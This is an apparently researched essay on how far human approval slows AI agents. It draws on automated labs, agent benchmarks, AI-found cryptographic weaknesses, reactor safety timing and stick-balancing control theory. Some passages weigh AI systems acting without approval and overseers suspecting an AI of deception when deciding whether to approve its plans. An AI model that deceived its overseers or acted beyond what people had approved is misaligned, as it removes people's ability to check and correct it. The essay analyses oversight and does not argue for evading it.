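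Approval can do a lot of harm even when it takes up a small share of the time. By 11 December, COVID-19 had killed more than 296,000 people in the United States, and delaying an effective vaccine by 18 days could lead to many more deaths. The wait cost was high even though the review was only 5% of the timeline. The harm also depended on how many doses were available. Moderna told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2021 that it had delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of 2020, enough for 8.9 million people, and just over 45 million by late February. It was still trying to double its monthly output. Authorising the vaccine earlier would have helped the people for whom doses were ready, but most Americans would still have had to wait for more to be made.

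### Automated laboratories

If waiting for human approval matters little because experiments are slow, it could matter more in laboratories that run themselves. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They aimed to lower the cost of making proteins in a mixture of ingredients extracted from cells, rather than in living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch.

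The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best mixture produced a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The last three rounds averaged roughly 20 days each.

The mixtures generally needed 20 hours to react, or sometimes 30 when the laboratory was busy. A 20-hour reaction took up only about 4% of a 20-day round, but people still had plenty to do. Each of the last three rounds involved between 48 and 128 plates, with dozens of mixtures on each. People prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and retested some of the best mixtures by hand. Between rounds, they also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and improved the way they prepared the cell extract. OpenAI listed the need for human oversight of such work among the project's limitations.

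If a person had taken a day to approve each of the last three rounds, the two months of work would have taken about 5% longer. If the laboratory had completed a round every day, which is close to the limit set by a 20-hour reaction, the same approvals would have doubled the time per round. Faster robots and better-organised supplies would have put this pressure on the approver, even if GPT-5 thought no faster.

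The case for having a person approve every plate was also weak because a bad design did little harm beyond wasting a plate. Software checked each design against the researchers' rules, including which ingredients the model could use and in what volumes. Only two of 480 plates were fundamentally flawed. In one, GPT-5 had overfilled the mixtures, and in the other, a unit conversion mistake left only two sugars in each well. A bad design could do much more harm in an automated laboratory working with dangerous viruses.

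At another laboratory, experiments run so fast that waiting for a human can lose a lot of work. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, described the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots make and test new materials day and night at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. When a rack jams or a powder runs out, the work stops, and the robots can't always restart it. The system then alerts a graduate student, who may be asleep and can log in from bed to try to fix the problem. An eight-hour stoppage loses as much experimental work as a researcher would do in about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. The student is fixing a fault rather than approving an experiment, but an unanswered request for approval would cause the same loss if the robots had nothing else to do.

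Checking the results can be slower still. A 2023 paper reported that the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later corrected the paper. Sisson concluded that people still have to verify and interpret what such laboratories produce.

Some automated laboratories run more experiments without making each one faster. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (2025) describes a planned system called Genesis that will grow yeast in 1,000 small reactors at once. The yeast will grow no faster than before, so a person approving the next round would have the same amount of time to decide but much more to read.

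### How long will today's users wait?

Most AI agents now in use don't run experiments, and they often wait for people instead. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how much delay organisations accept from these agents. Between April and November 2025 they surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams. They analysed 86 systems that were in use or on trial with real users.

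Of the 53 respondents who answered the question about delay, 66% said their agent could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% set no explicit limit. Only 5 of the 20 teams interviewed needed real-time responses, including teams building voice agents, which have to keep up with a conversation. The other 15 teams' agents could work in the background, and some handled requests in hourly or overnight batches. One prepared requests for medical insurers to approve treatments, a job that would otherwise take up clinicians' time. Teams accepted these delays because agents that took minutes were still about ten times faster than the people who had done the work before.

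This is encouraging for human approval, but only indirectly, since the survey measured tolerance of slow agents, not slow approvers. An organisation that will wait five minutes for an agent's answer may not wait until the next morning for a manager to read it. An agent may also need approval several times during one task, which would multiply the delay. Because the agents of 2025 were slow, developers probably chose jobs for them that could tolerate delay. Faster agents could take on more urgent work, and a survey about those agents might find much less patience.

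Pan and colleagues provide some more direct evidence. In their study, 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and several interviewees described people making the final check on an agent's work. In one case, an agent diagnosed faults in computer systems and recommended repairs, which engineers carried out themselves. These organisations were already accepting delays from human involvement to improve reliability, which respondents named as their main difficulty. The sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional contacts, and the companies that agreed to take part may have been more cautious than others.

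How long human review remains a small part of the delay depends partly on whom the AI agents are waiting for. If an insurer takes two days to answer a request for treatment, an hour for a clinician to check the request adds about 2% to the wait. If the insurer starts using an AI that answers in a minute, the clinician's hour becomes almost all of the delay.

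## Can a faster thinker shorten the wait?

The insurer's two-day wait can shrink to a minute because most of it is office work. Experiments are harder to speed up, but a fast AI could look for ways to run fewer or quicker ones. If it succeeds, the environment's response time can shrink, and so can the time people have to approve the next step.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* is a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It argues that minds that think a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, as Amdahl's law implies, but would have every reason to speed up the steps that remain slow. The page lists several ways they could do this.

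### Replacing slow experiments

The easiest substitute for a new experiment is existing data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Measuring them all in laboratories might have taken millions of researcher-years. AlphaFold needs no new experiment to make a prediction, but it learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent the previous half-century measuring.

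Simulation works best where people already know the rules that govern what is being simulated. AIs can learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation, because engineers know how a robot's joints move. But nobody knows everything a new drug might do in the body, and a simulation won't show any side effect that depends on something its designers left out.

A fast thinker could also replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. Suppose a one-day test gives the right answer 70% of the time. Running 15 of them at once and taking the majority result gives the right answer 95% of the time, still in one day. This works only if the tests' errors are independent. If cells give the opposite answer from people for one drug in ten, any number of tests on cells can't be right about more than nine drugs in ten.

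Another approach is to run complicated tests whose results take a lot of thought to interpret. For example, a laboratory can find one contaminated sample among 1,000 with ten tests run at once, instead of testing up to 1,000 samples individually. It numbers the samples in binary and mixes ten pools, one for each digit. Each pool contains a little of every sample whose number has a 1 in that position, so the contaminated sample's number has a 1 for each pool that tests positive and a 0 for each that tests negative.

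Sometimes a quicker test is available. Doctors can check after a few months whether cancer patients' tumours have shrunk, instead of following the patients for five years. But drugs that shrink tumours don't always help people live longer, so the quicker test measures something slightly different. The supplement suggests more futuristic shortcuts, such as ordering a single bacterium whose genes make every drug the AI wants to try.

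Finally, an AI could skip the test by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Such a design usually costs more, and it fails if none of the ten is right.

Running several tests in parallel takes as long as running one, so a person has the same time to decide whether to approve the next step but more results to read. A quicker test leaves the person less time. Skipping the test removes the wait, along with evidence the person could have used to check the AI's reasoning.

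### Genomes, eclipses and satellite clocks

The supplement supports its case with historical examples such as the Human Genome Project. Planners expected the project to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. The supplement credits people who kept noticing bottlenecks and working on them, and says that most of the mapping happened in the final two years, with better methods and equipment. The burst of progress came somewhat earlier, since the project announced a draft covering about 90% of the genome in June 2000, nearly three years before it finished. Either way, the project overcame a bottleneck that had looked fixed.

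The Human Genome Project took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen, or 13% less time. It spent much of its first decade making rougher maps and developing the methods that later made it fast. The last 8% of the genome, much of it repetitive, wasn't finished until 2022, after the arrival of machines that could read longer pieces of DNA. Faster thinkers might have invented those machines sooner, but they would still have had to build and test them.

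The supplement uses Einstein's general theory of relativity as its example of doing without an experiment. By its account, astronomers took eight years to test the theory on new data, by measuring how the sun bent starlight during an eclipse in 1919. The supplement argues that this delay held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, and careful thinkers could tell it was right.

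The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein first proposed looking for the effect during an eclipse. His prediction then was half the correct value. He corrected it in 1915, when he completed the theory, without any measurement of the effect. Thinking alone can therefore do a lot, but relying on it is risky. Even Einstein had the wrong number for four years, and a successful eclipse expedition would have revealed the error. War stopped a German attempt in 1914.

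Mercury's orbit also shows why old data may not settle a question. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier concluded from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that there must be another planet, and observers found Neptune very close to where he had predicted. He later explained Mercury's irregularities in the same way, with a planet near the sun that turned out not to exist. His reasoning was sensible both times, and astronomers had to look through telescopes to find out which planet existed.

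According to the supplement, the rule that only new observations count is a crutch for a civilisation whose scientists suffer from hindsight bias and sometimes cheat. Better reasoners could do without it. But people deciding whether to approve an AI's plan often can't tell how well it has reasoned, and they may suspect it of mistakes or even deception, so they may need the experiment even if the AI doesn't. The wait then becomes shorter only if they accept less evidence or if the AI can act without their approval.

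The supplement's example of a design that works whether or not a theory is right is GPS. Einstein's theory predicts that a clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. According to the supplement, engineers gave the satellites two clocks, one that took this into account and one that didn't. In the usual account, a test satellite launched in 1977 carried a correction that engineers could switch on. They left it off for about 20 days, found the clock ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then switched it on. The design let them launch before everyone agreed about the theory, but they still ran the experiment and had to decide what to do when the result came in.

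### How far ahead can anyone predict?

An AI can safely skip an experiment only if it can predict the result. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) discusses the objection that some things are unpredictable however much thought goes into them. In weather forecasting, for instance, small errors in the initial measurements grow with time. If these errors double every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead requires initial measurements 32 times as accurate, which faster thinking does not provide.

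Kaj Sotala, an AI researcher, accepted that such limits exist but doubted that humans are close to them. He cited a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best volunteers, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away as accurately as the others predicted events 100 days away. Despite having no special expertise in most of the questions, the superforecasters also beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Sotala noted that people can usually handle only about three causes when they imagine how a situation will unfold, while computer models can include thousands of variables.

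This is good evidence that better thinking can sometimes replace waiting, but it shows only a threefold improvement, on questions where some foresight was possible. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

Sotala also stressed that people learn to predict well only where they get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do and intelligence analysts often don't. An AI that learns from feedback has a similar problem with events that take years to unfold. It may need the results of a great many slow experiments of a given kind before it can predict well enough to do without them.

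### Smaller, faster devices

If slow equipment is holding an AI back, it can try to improve the equipment. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) observes that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that in most fields the researchers limit the pace of work. But in astronomy and particle physics, every minute on the instruments is booked. Nobody can speed up a human brain, so there has been little reason to build instruments much faster than the people who use them. Faster thinkers would create a reason to build such instruments.

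One way to make a device faster is to make it smaller. Sandberg, drawing on the work of the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, estimated how long a controller has to wait for a device to respond to a command. In seconds, the wait is roughly

(2/v + K) × L

where L is the device's size, v is the speed of the signals and K measures how sluggish the device is. The wait is proportional to size, so if a robot arm a metre long takes a second to respond, a similar device a millimetre long should take about a thousandth of a second. To an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, the tiny device would seem as responsive as the arm seems to us. It would have to be close to the computer, because signals take time to travel.

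Fast devices also need fast sensors, and Sandberg pointed out that less light or sound reaches a sensor in a shorter interval. If a detector receives 1,000 photons a second, it can measure brightness to within about 10% ten times a second. At a thousand readings a second, it would receive about one photon per reading, too few to measure brightness usefully. Making a device smaller also doesn't speed up everything inside it. Bacteria in a tiny droplet still take their usual time to divide, and drug trials still have to be run on whole patients.

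Yudkowsky also noted that new instruments take longer to build than new algorithms take to write, but he expected the total delay to look fairly short from the outside. He compared a fast AI to a "high-speed human civilization trapped in a box with slow Internet access", which would put all its effort into getting faster ways to act. One route he suggested was to work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone, after which molecular machinery might follow very soon. AlphaFold had largely solved the protein problem by 2020, but the machinery did not soon follow. This is weak evidence against him, since he was imagining a far more capable AI doing the next step, but it shows that a lot of physical work can remain after the intellectual part of a problem is solved.

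### Mathematics without experiments

Yudkowsky gave mathematics as an example of a field held back only by the speed of human thought, and AI has now removed much of that limit. Codebreaking is largely mathematics. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to develop a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme.

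Human approval can easily become the slowest step in such work, but computers can speed up approval too. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages, and a person would need years to check it. Once a computer has checked a proof, people mainly have to confirm that it checked the right statement. For this proof, the statement is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Checking the definitions behind that statement would take much longer than reading it.

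Checking a result still requires expertise. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), warned that a formal proof is only as good as the wording of its theorem, and human experts often have to check that wording. The attack on HAWK was much easier to verify because anyone could run the code for a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the secret keys. A finding about the common cipher AES was harder to confirm because it only made an existing kind of attack faster.

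### AI research and the wait for computation

AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and biology. An AI can write a new training method quickly, but researchers usually have to run it to find out whether it works, and they often wait days for the result. Better algorithms can shorten that wait by reducing the computation needed. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, an experiment that takes 30 days now would take 10 days on the same chips a year from now. However, developers have also been building larger models, and the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

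If AI improves the algorithms, and better algorithms make for better AI researchers, each advance could help produce the next. Progress keeps accelerating if software efficiency more than doubles each time research effort doubles, and slows down if it less than doubles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of acceleration at roughly even.

Suppose research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If each doubling of effort yields 1.5 doublings of efficiency, the next two efficiency doublings take about 9.5 and 7.6 months. If it yields only 0.7, they take about 16 and 22 months. These figures leave out any fixed computing time. If each efficiency doubling also requires three months of training runs that nobody can shorten, no doubling can take less than three months, however good the AI researchers become.

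The best outside evidence on how fast this is happening comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate from a measure combining many benchmarks was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including every developer's models lowered that estimate to 1.4. METR guessed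 that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

A doubling is a big change for a field that was already moving fast, but it is tiny compared with how much faster an AI writes code than a person does. We also can't tell from a single estimate whether progress will keep accelerating or has had a one-off boost.

OpenAI's figures suggest one reason the overall gain is still small. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. An earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), expected overall progress to lag behind measures such as how much code researchers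 write, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. People at the company still set research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Those decisions can usually wait, but, as with faster experiments, the same wait takes up a larger share of a shorter project. If a better model takes six months to produce, a month of safety tests is a sixth of that time. If it takes three months, the tests are a third. The developer can still take the month, but how much it loses by doing so depends mainly on its rivals.

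### Holding back a finished result

When an AI has finished thinking, people can still decide whether anyone acts on the result. In July 2026 Anthropic published the attacks on HAWK and on a reduced form of AES in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither affected any system in use. In December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reported a more dangerous discovery: while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

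The companies also kept the exact dates of the discoveries secret, so outsiders don't know how long the models took. This hardly matters for the decision about disclosure. Whether the models needed an hour or a month, people then had to replace the vulnerable cryptography before someone else found the same weaknesses. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for the move to newer standards to speed up immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

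How long such a secret lasts depends on how many others are looking and how good they are. As an illustration, the table assumes that each other capable group would take two years on average to find a weakness, with the same chance of success every month. It shows the chance that nobody else has found the weakness after seven months, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have finished their move, and after three years, when slower organisations might still be working on theirs.

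| Other groups looking | Still secret after 7 months | Still secret after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 22% |
| 2 | 56% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | Less than 0.1% |

If AI made every group twice as fast, the effect would be the same as doubling the number of groups. So the time a group has to decide depends on the speed of other groups' AIs, not its own.

The real numbers are unknown. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, though the companies did not say whether they had found the same ones. Defense One (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were introducing a growing family of models with similar capabilities. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), supported careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay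 inside one country or a handful of AI laboratories. She concluded that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the joint statement also says that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

Even a warning can reveal information that helps attackers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing. Prince told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of cryptography. Defenders need to know this to decide what to replace first, but attackers can also use it to decide where to look.

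US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026). But some of the harm may already be under way, since the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later. Replacing the cryptography next year will not protect a message that someone has already copied. Keeping the decryption method secret might protect it until someone else finds the method.

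## Where do physical events outrun people, and can AI keep up?

People have months to replace weak cryptography, but a car crash is over in about a fifth of a second. Engineers handed decisions that fast to machines long before modern AI, and most of those machines are very simple.

### Airbags, trains and power lines

An airbag's controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds to tell a crash from a pothole. According to Clemson University, the bag reaches full size about 50 milliseconds after the car detects the crash. SlashGear's *How Do Airbags Deploy So Quickly In A Crash?* puts the length of an average crash at around 200 milliseconds. A person takes about that long just to press a button when a light comes on, so anyone who had to approve the airbag would answer as the crash ended.

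Firing the airbag can also injure people, because the bag comes out at about 200 miles an hour. Some cars therefore adjust its force to the severity of the crash and the passenger's size and position. Designers weighed these harms years before any particular crash, which is a form of approval in advance.

Earthquakes give slightly more warning. A quake sends out weak, fast waves followed by slower, destructive ones. If they travel at 6 and 3.5 kilometres a second, a sensor beside a railway picks up a quake 100 kilometres away about 12 seconds before the strong shaking arrives. Japan's bullet trains use such warnings to brake automatically, and a false alarm only delays them. A train travelling at 300 kilometres an hour slows by about 3 kilometres an hour each second, so it can't stop in 12 seconds. But if someone took ten seconds to approve the braking, the train would be going about 30 kilometres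 an hour faster when the shaking began.

Sensors closer to an earthquake's source give more warning. In March 2011, a sensor on the coast triggered the brakes on bullet trains in north-east Japan about a minute before the strongest shaking, and no bullet train carrying passengers derailed.

When a high-voltage line short-circuits, automatic switches usually disconnect it within about a tenth of a second. Until they do, nearby generators can't deliver their power, so they speed up and get ahead of the rest of the grid. For example, a generator on a 50-hertz grid might store as much energy in its spinning parts as it produces in five seconds. If it suddenly can't deliver any power, it will be about 900t² degrees ahead after t seconds. That is 9 degrees after a tenth of a second, 81 degrees after three-tenths, and two and a half turns after one second. Long before one second has passed, the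 grid can no longer pull the generator back into step.

These switches respond to local conditions and sometimes make matters worse. On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and failed within about 40 minutes, which left other lines overloaded. The operators could have relieved those lines by cutting off some customers, but their alarm software had failed and they didn't realise how serious things were. Then an automatic switch reacted to a heavy load as if it were a short circuit and disconnected another major line. Within about seven minutes the failure had spread to New York and Ontario, and around 50 million people lost power. Nobody could have approved each disconnection during those seven minutes. In the hour before, people had enough time to act but, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, lacked the information they needed.

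### Thirty minutes for the operators

Engineers can also design a process to leave people enough time. Under the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a nuclear plant should stay safe for about 30 minutes after a fault without anyone doing anything. Faults that need a faster response should trigger safety systems automatically. Those systems must also have enough capacity, for example enough cooling water that nobody has to open a valve early on.

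The 30 minutes start when the plant alerts its operators. ONR bases the figure on the view that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet understand what is happening. It did not derive the figure from measurements of how long operators need, which varies from fault to fault.

Suppose operators need 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 5 minutes to open a valve. The plant's safety analysts still can't assume that the operators will start opening the valve before minute 30, so the automatic systems must handle the fault alone until at least minute 35. If the diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the systems must do so until minute 45.

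Operators are free to act sooner. They can start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to rescue one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. ONR also accepts less than half an hour for simple tasks, such as a crane driver stopping the crane after a clear alarm.

The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set out how to decide which safety actions a plant could leave to its operators and which it had to automate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered whether to require more automation, and its analysis in *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, when they had more time, while automatic controls would fail once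 in 10,000.

The NRC nevertheless closed the matter in 2000 without new requirements. It had estimated that the extra automation would cost $72 million across 143 plants, and concluded that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the problem. The NRC described one reactor where operators had to complete more than ten manual steps to keep emergency water flowing to the core once a storage tank ran low. Engineers set the alarm to go off at a water level that would give the operators time to act.

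### Why delay defeats control

An airbag fires once, but many processes need constant correction. If a process is unstable, meaning small errors grow by themselves, delay makes every correction less accurate.

Balancing a stick upright on your palm is a familiar example. Many people expect a short stick to be easier, but it is harder, because it falls faster. A small tilt grows in proportion to e^(pt), where t is time and p is the growth rate. For a light stick,

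p = √(g/l)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and l is two-thirds of the stick's actual length. If your hand responds after a delay of τ, the tilt has meanwhile grown by a factor of e^(pτ).

*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) proves that the same factor limits how well anyone can balance the stick. Nobody can see exactly where the stick is, and errors in judging its position lead to wrong corrections. In the worst case, the stick strays at least e^(pτ) times as far as the error that caused it. This limit holds for any strategy, so greater intelligence can't lower it unless it shortens the delay.

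Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay, most of it due to vision. The table applies their formula to three sticks. It also shows what would happen if each movement had to wait one second for a person's approval, or if a machine with a total delay of 0.01 seconds did the balancing.

| Length of stick | Time for a tilt to double | Person, 0.3 s delay | Person plus approval, 1.3 s | Machine, 0.01 s |
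|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0.18 s | 3.2 times | 150 times | 1.04 times |
| 25 cm | 0.09 s | 10 times | 21,000 times | 1.08 times |
| 10 cm | 0.06 s | 38 times | 7 million times | 1.13 times |

If a person misjudges the position of the metre stick by a millimetre, the stick may stray about 3 millimetres, which is easy to correct. The same mistake with the 10-centimetre stick may send it nearly 4 centimetres off, and it will probably fall. A one-second wait for approval makes even the metre stick impossible to balance.

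Leong and Doyle call their model, which allows movement in only one dimension, "grossly oversimplified", but its main predictions are easy to check at home with an extendable pointer. They also found that where the person looks matters a lot. If you can see only a point a third of the way up a metre stick, the minimum error rises from about 3 times to 18 times. That is as bad as adding almost half a second of delay, so giving a controller better information can help as much as making it faster.

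The same formula works for anything that grows exponentially. During a delay, the problem grows by a factor of 2^(delay/doubling time). If a fault doubles in size every hour, waiting ten minutes for approval lets it grow by 12%. If it doubles every minute, the same wait lets it grow about a thousandfold. So human approval is practical when people can answer in much less time than the problem takes to double.

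Nuclear reactors are controllable only because fission releases some neutrons late. In a typical reactor, most neutrons cause another fission within about a tenth of a millisecond. If all neutrons did, and each generation were 0.1% larger than the last, the power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge after a delay, often of several seconds. While the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons, the same 0.1% excess raises the power by only 1% or 2% a second, which leaves time to move the control rods.

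### How fast are today's AI agents?

General-purpose AI agents often decide no faster than people do, although the argument from the AI's speed assumes that AI is faster. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 50 computer tasks that didn't pause while the models worked. Twenty were games, such as steering a moving snake towards apples. The other 30 took place on imitation websites, where an agent might have to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. Twenty-seven people recruited online also tried the tasks with a mouse and keyboard.

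When each task paused while the model was thinking, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of them at its high reasoning setting. When the tasks kept running, it completed 14% in its best run and 12% in the other two. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to about 24%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 43% on average and took about four seconds over each decision. It succeeded in all three attempts on only 36% of the tasks.

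| | People | Best AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 72.0% | 31.7% |
| Web tasks | 7.3% | 52.2% |

In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the AI agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. There would have been no point in replacing the human player with an AI or in having a person approve the AI's actions.

The web tasks came with detailed, unfamiliar rules, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the agents learned them faster than people did. People could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, but they still usually ran out of time or made a mistake. That is discouraging for human approval, although the people had to do the whole task themselves. Approving only the final bid would have been much less work, and the researchers did not test this.

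Thinking longer did not always help. When the tasks paused while the models thought, a higher reasoning setting improved the results of all six models compared. When the tasks kept running, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average success from 18% to 11%. In one game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit but kept rechecking its coordinates and took 12.5 seconds to make its first move.

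Faster computers would solve part of the problem. To estimate how much, the researchers ignored the real delay and advanced the clock according to how many tokens, or fragments of words, a model produced. The table shows the success rates of four models at their low reasoning setting.

| Model | 32 tokens a second | 64 tokens a second | 128 tokens a second | Task paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 44% | 56% | 62% |
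| Kimi K3 | 22% | 24% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 54% | 58% | 60% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 would gain a lot from faster text generation. Gemini 3.8 Flash would gain almost nothing, yet in real time it completed only 27% of the tasks at the same setting, so much of its delay must have come from something other than writing text, such as processing screenshots or sending data over the internet. As with the stick, the total delay matters, and thinking is only part of it.

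Even with unlimited time, all four models failed at least 38% of the tasks at this setting. This may be partly because they saw a new screenshot only once a second and could miss anything brief. An AI judge attributed 41% of 2,326 failures on the real clock mainly to poor handling of time, such as thinking too long, missing a change on the screen or waiting when it was time to act. In a highway game, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear road to its right, but it waited a second and crashed.

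The researchers chose these tasks because timing was crucial, so the low scores don't mean that agents fail this often at ordinary office work.

### When AI takes longer than its approver

An AI can even take longer to make a decision than a person would take to approve it. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek models on three simple games: crossing a busy road, playing Snake and cooking with a partner. Each game moved on after the model had generated a set number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen a move.

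DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored an average of 0.92 out of 1 when it could produce 32,000 tokens between steps of the game, but only 0.05 when it could produce 4,000. The snake had moved by the time R1 finished planning, so following the plan sent it into a wall. DeepSeek V3, which reasons much less before answering, kept up with the games, but its score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions to 0.15 on the hard ones.

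In a repeat of the test on a real clock, each game advanced every six minutes. R1 scored 0.12 at crossing the road, 0.04 at Snake and zero at cooking. A person could have approved a move in Snake within seconds, so the AI's thinking took nearly all the time in this test. R1 dates from early 2025 and was slow even then, but models that reason at length still face the same trade-off.

Wen and colleagues got much better results by running both models at once. R1 kept planning while V3 made each move in time, using whatever R1 had worked out so far. Measured in wall-clock time, the pair scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 in the three games.

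Training can also help a single model. Schneider and colleagues argue that today's agents handle time badly because they learn in synchronous environments. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on real-time versions of Frogger and Snake that gradually sped up. The model received new information while it was reasoning.

They then tested it on a version of Frogger it hadn't seen before, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back. At the fastest setting, the game advanced every 50 tokens. At the 64 tokens a second that Tang and colleagues used, 50 tokens take about 0.8 seconds.

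| How the model learned | Games won | Lost while still thinking | Lost through a bad move |
|---|---|---|---|
| In games that waited | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| With a fixed limit on its thinking | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| In games that gradually sped up | 69% | 19% | 12% |

The model trained in games that paused while it thought never made a bad move, but it also never won. Cutting off its thinking at a fixed point solved that problem but created another. The third model had learned when it had time to think. In Snake, most of the improvement at the highest speed came from training in games that didn't pause, which raised the average score from 0.02 to 0.55. The other two changes raised it to 0.85.

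This suggests that general AI agents may not stay slow for long. But Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model on two simple games, and they measured time in tokens. Their method also requires slowing the game down at the start of training. Nobody can do that with real traffic, though a simulator might work instead. If the method works more widely, companies could give AI agents many jobs that are now too fast for them, and some of those jobs would leave no time for a person to approve each step.

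### Controllers that act in milliseconds

Specialised controllers are already fast enough for such jobs. In 2023, the developers of Swift, a neural network, reported that it had beaten three champion pilots at drone racing. It responded to what it saw in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. But it was built to race drones on a known course and could not do other tasks, such as buying a ticket or reading an email.

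GPT-6 Astra can do those things but takes four seconds to act. To balance a stick with as little error as a person balancing a metre stick, it would need one almost 180 metres long. Companies have started to offer general models designed for quick decisions, but so far these models are much less capable. Jev 1.13, the fastest model in Realtime-Bench, needed about half a second per decision and completed 12% of the tasks. It couldn't succeed at the games because it couldn't process images.

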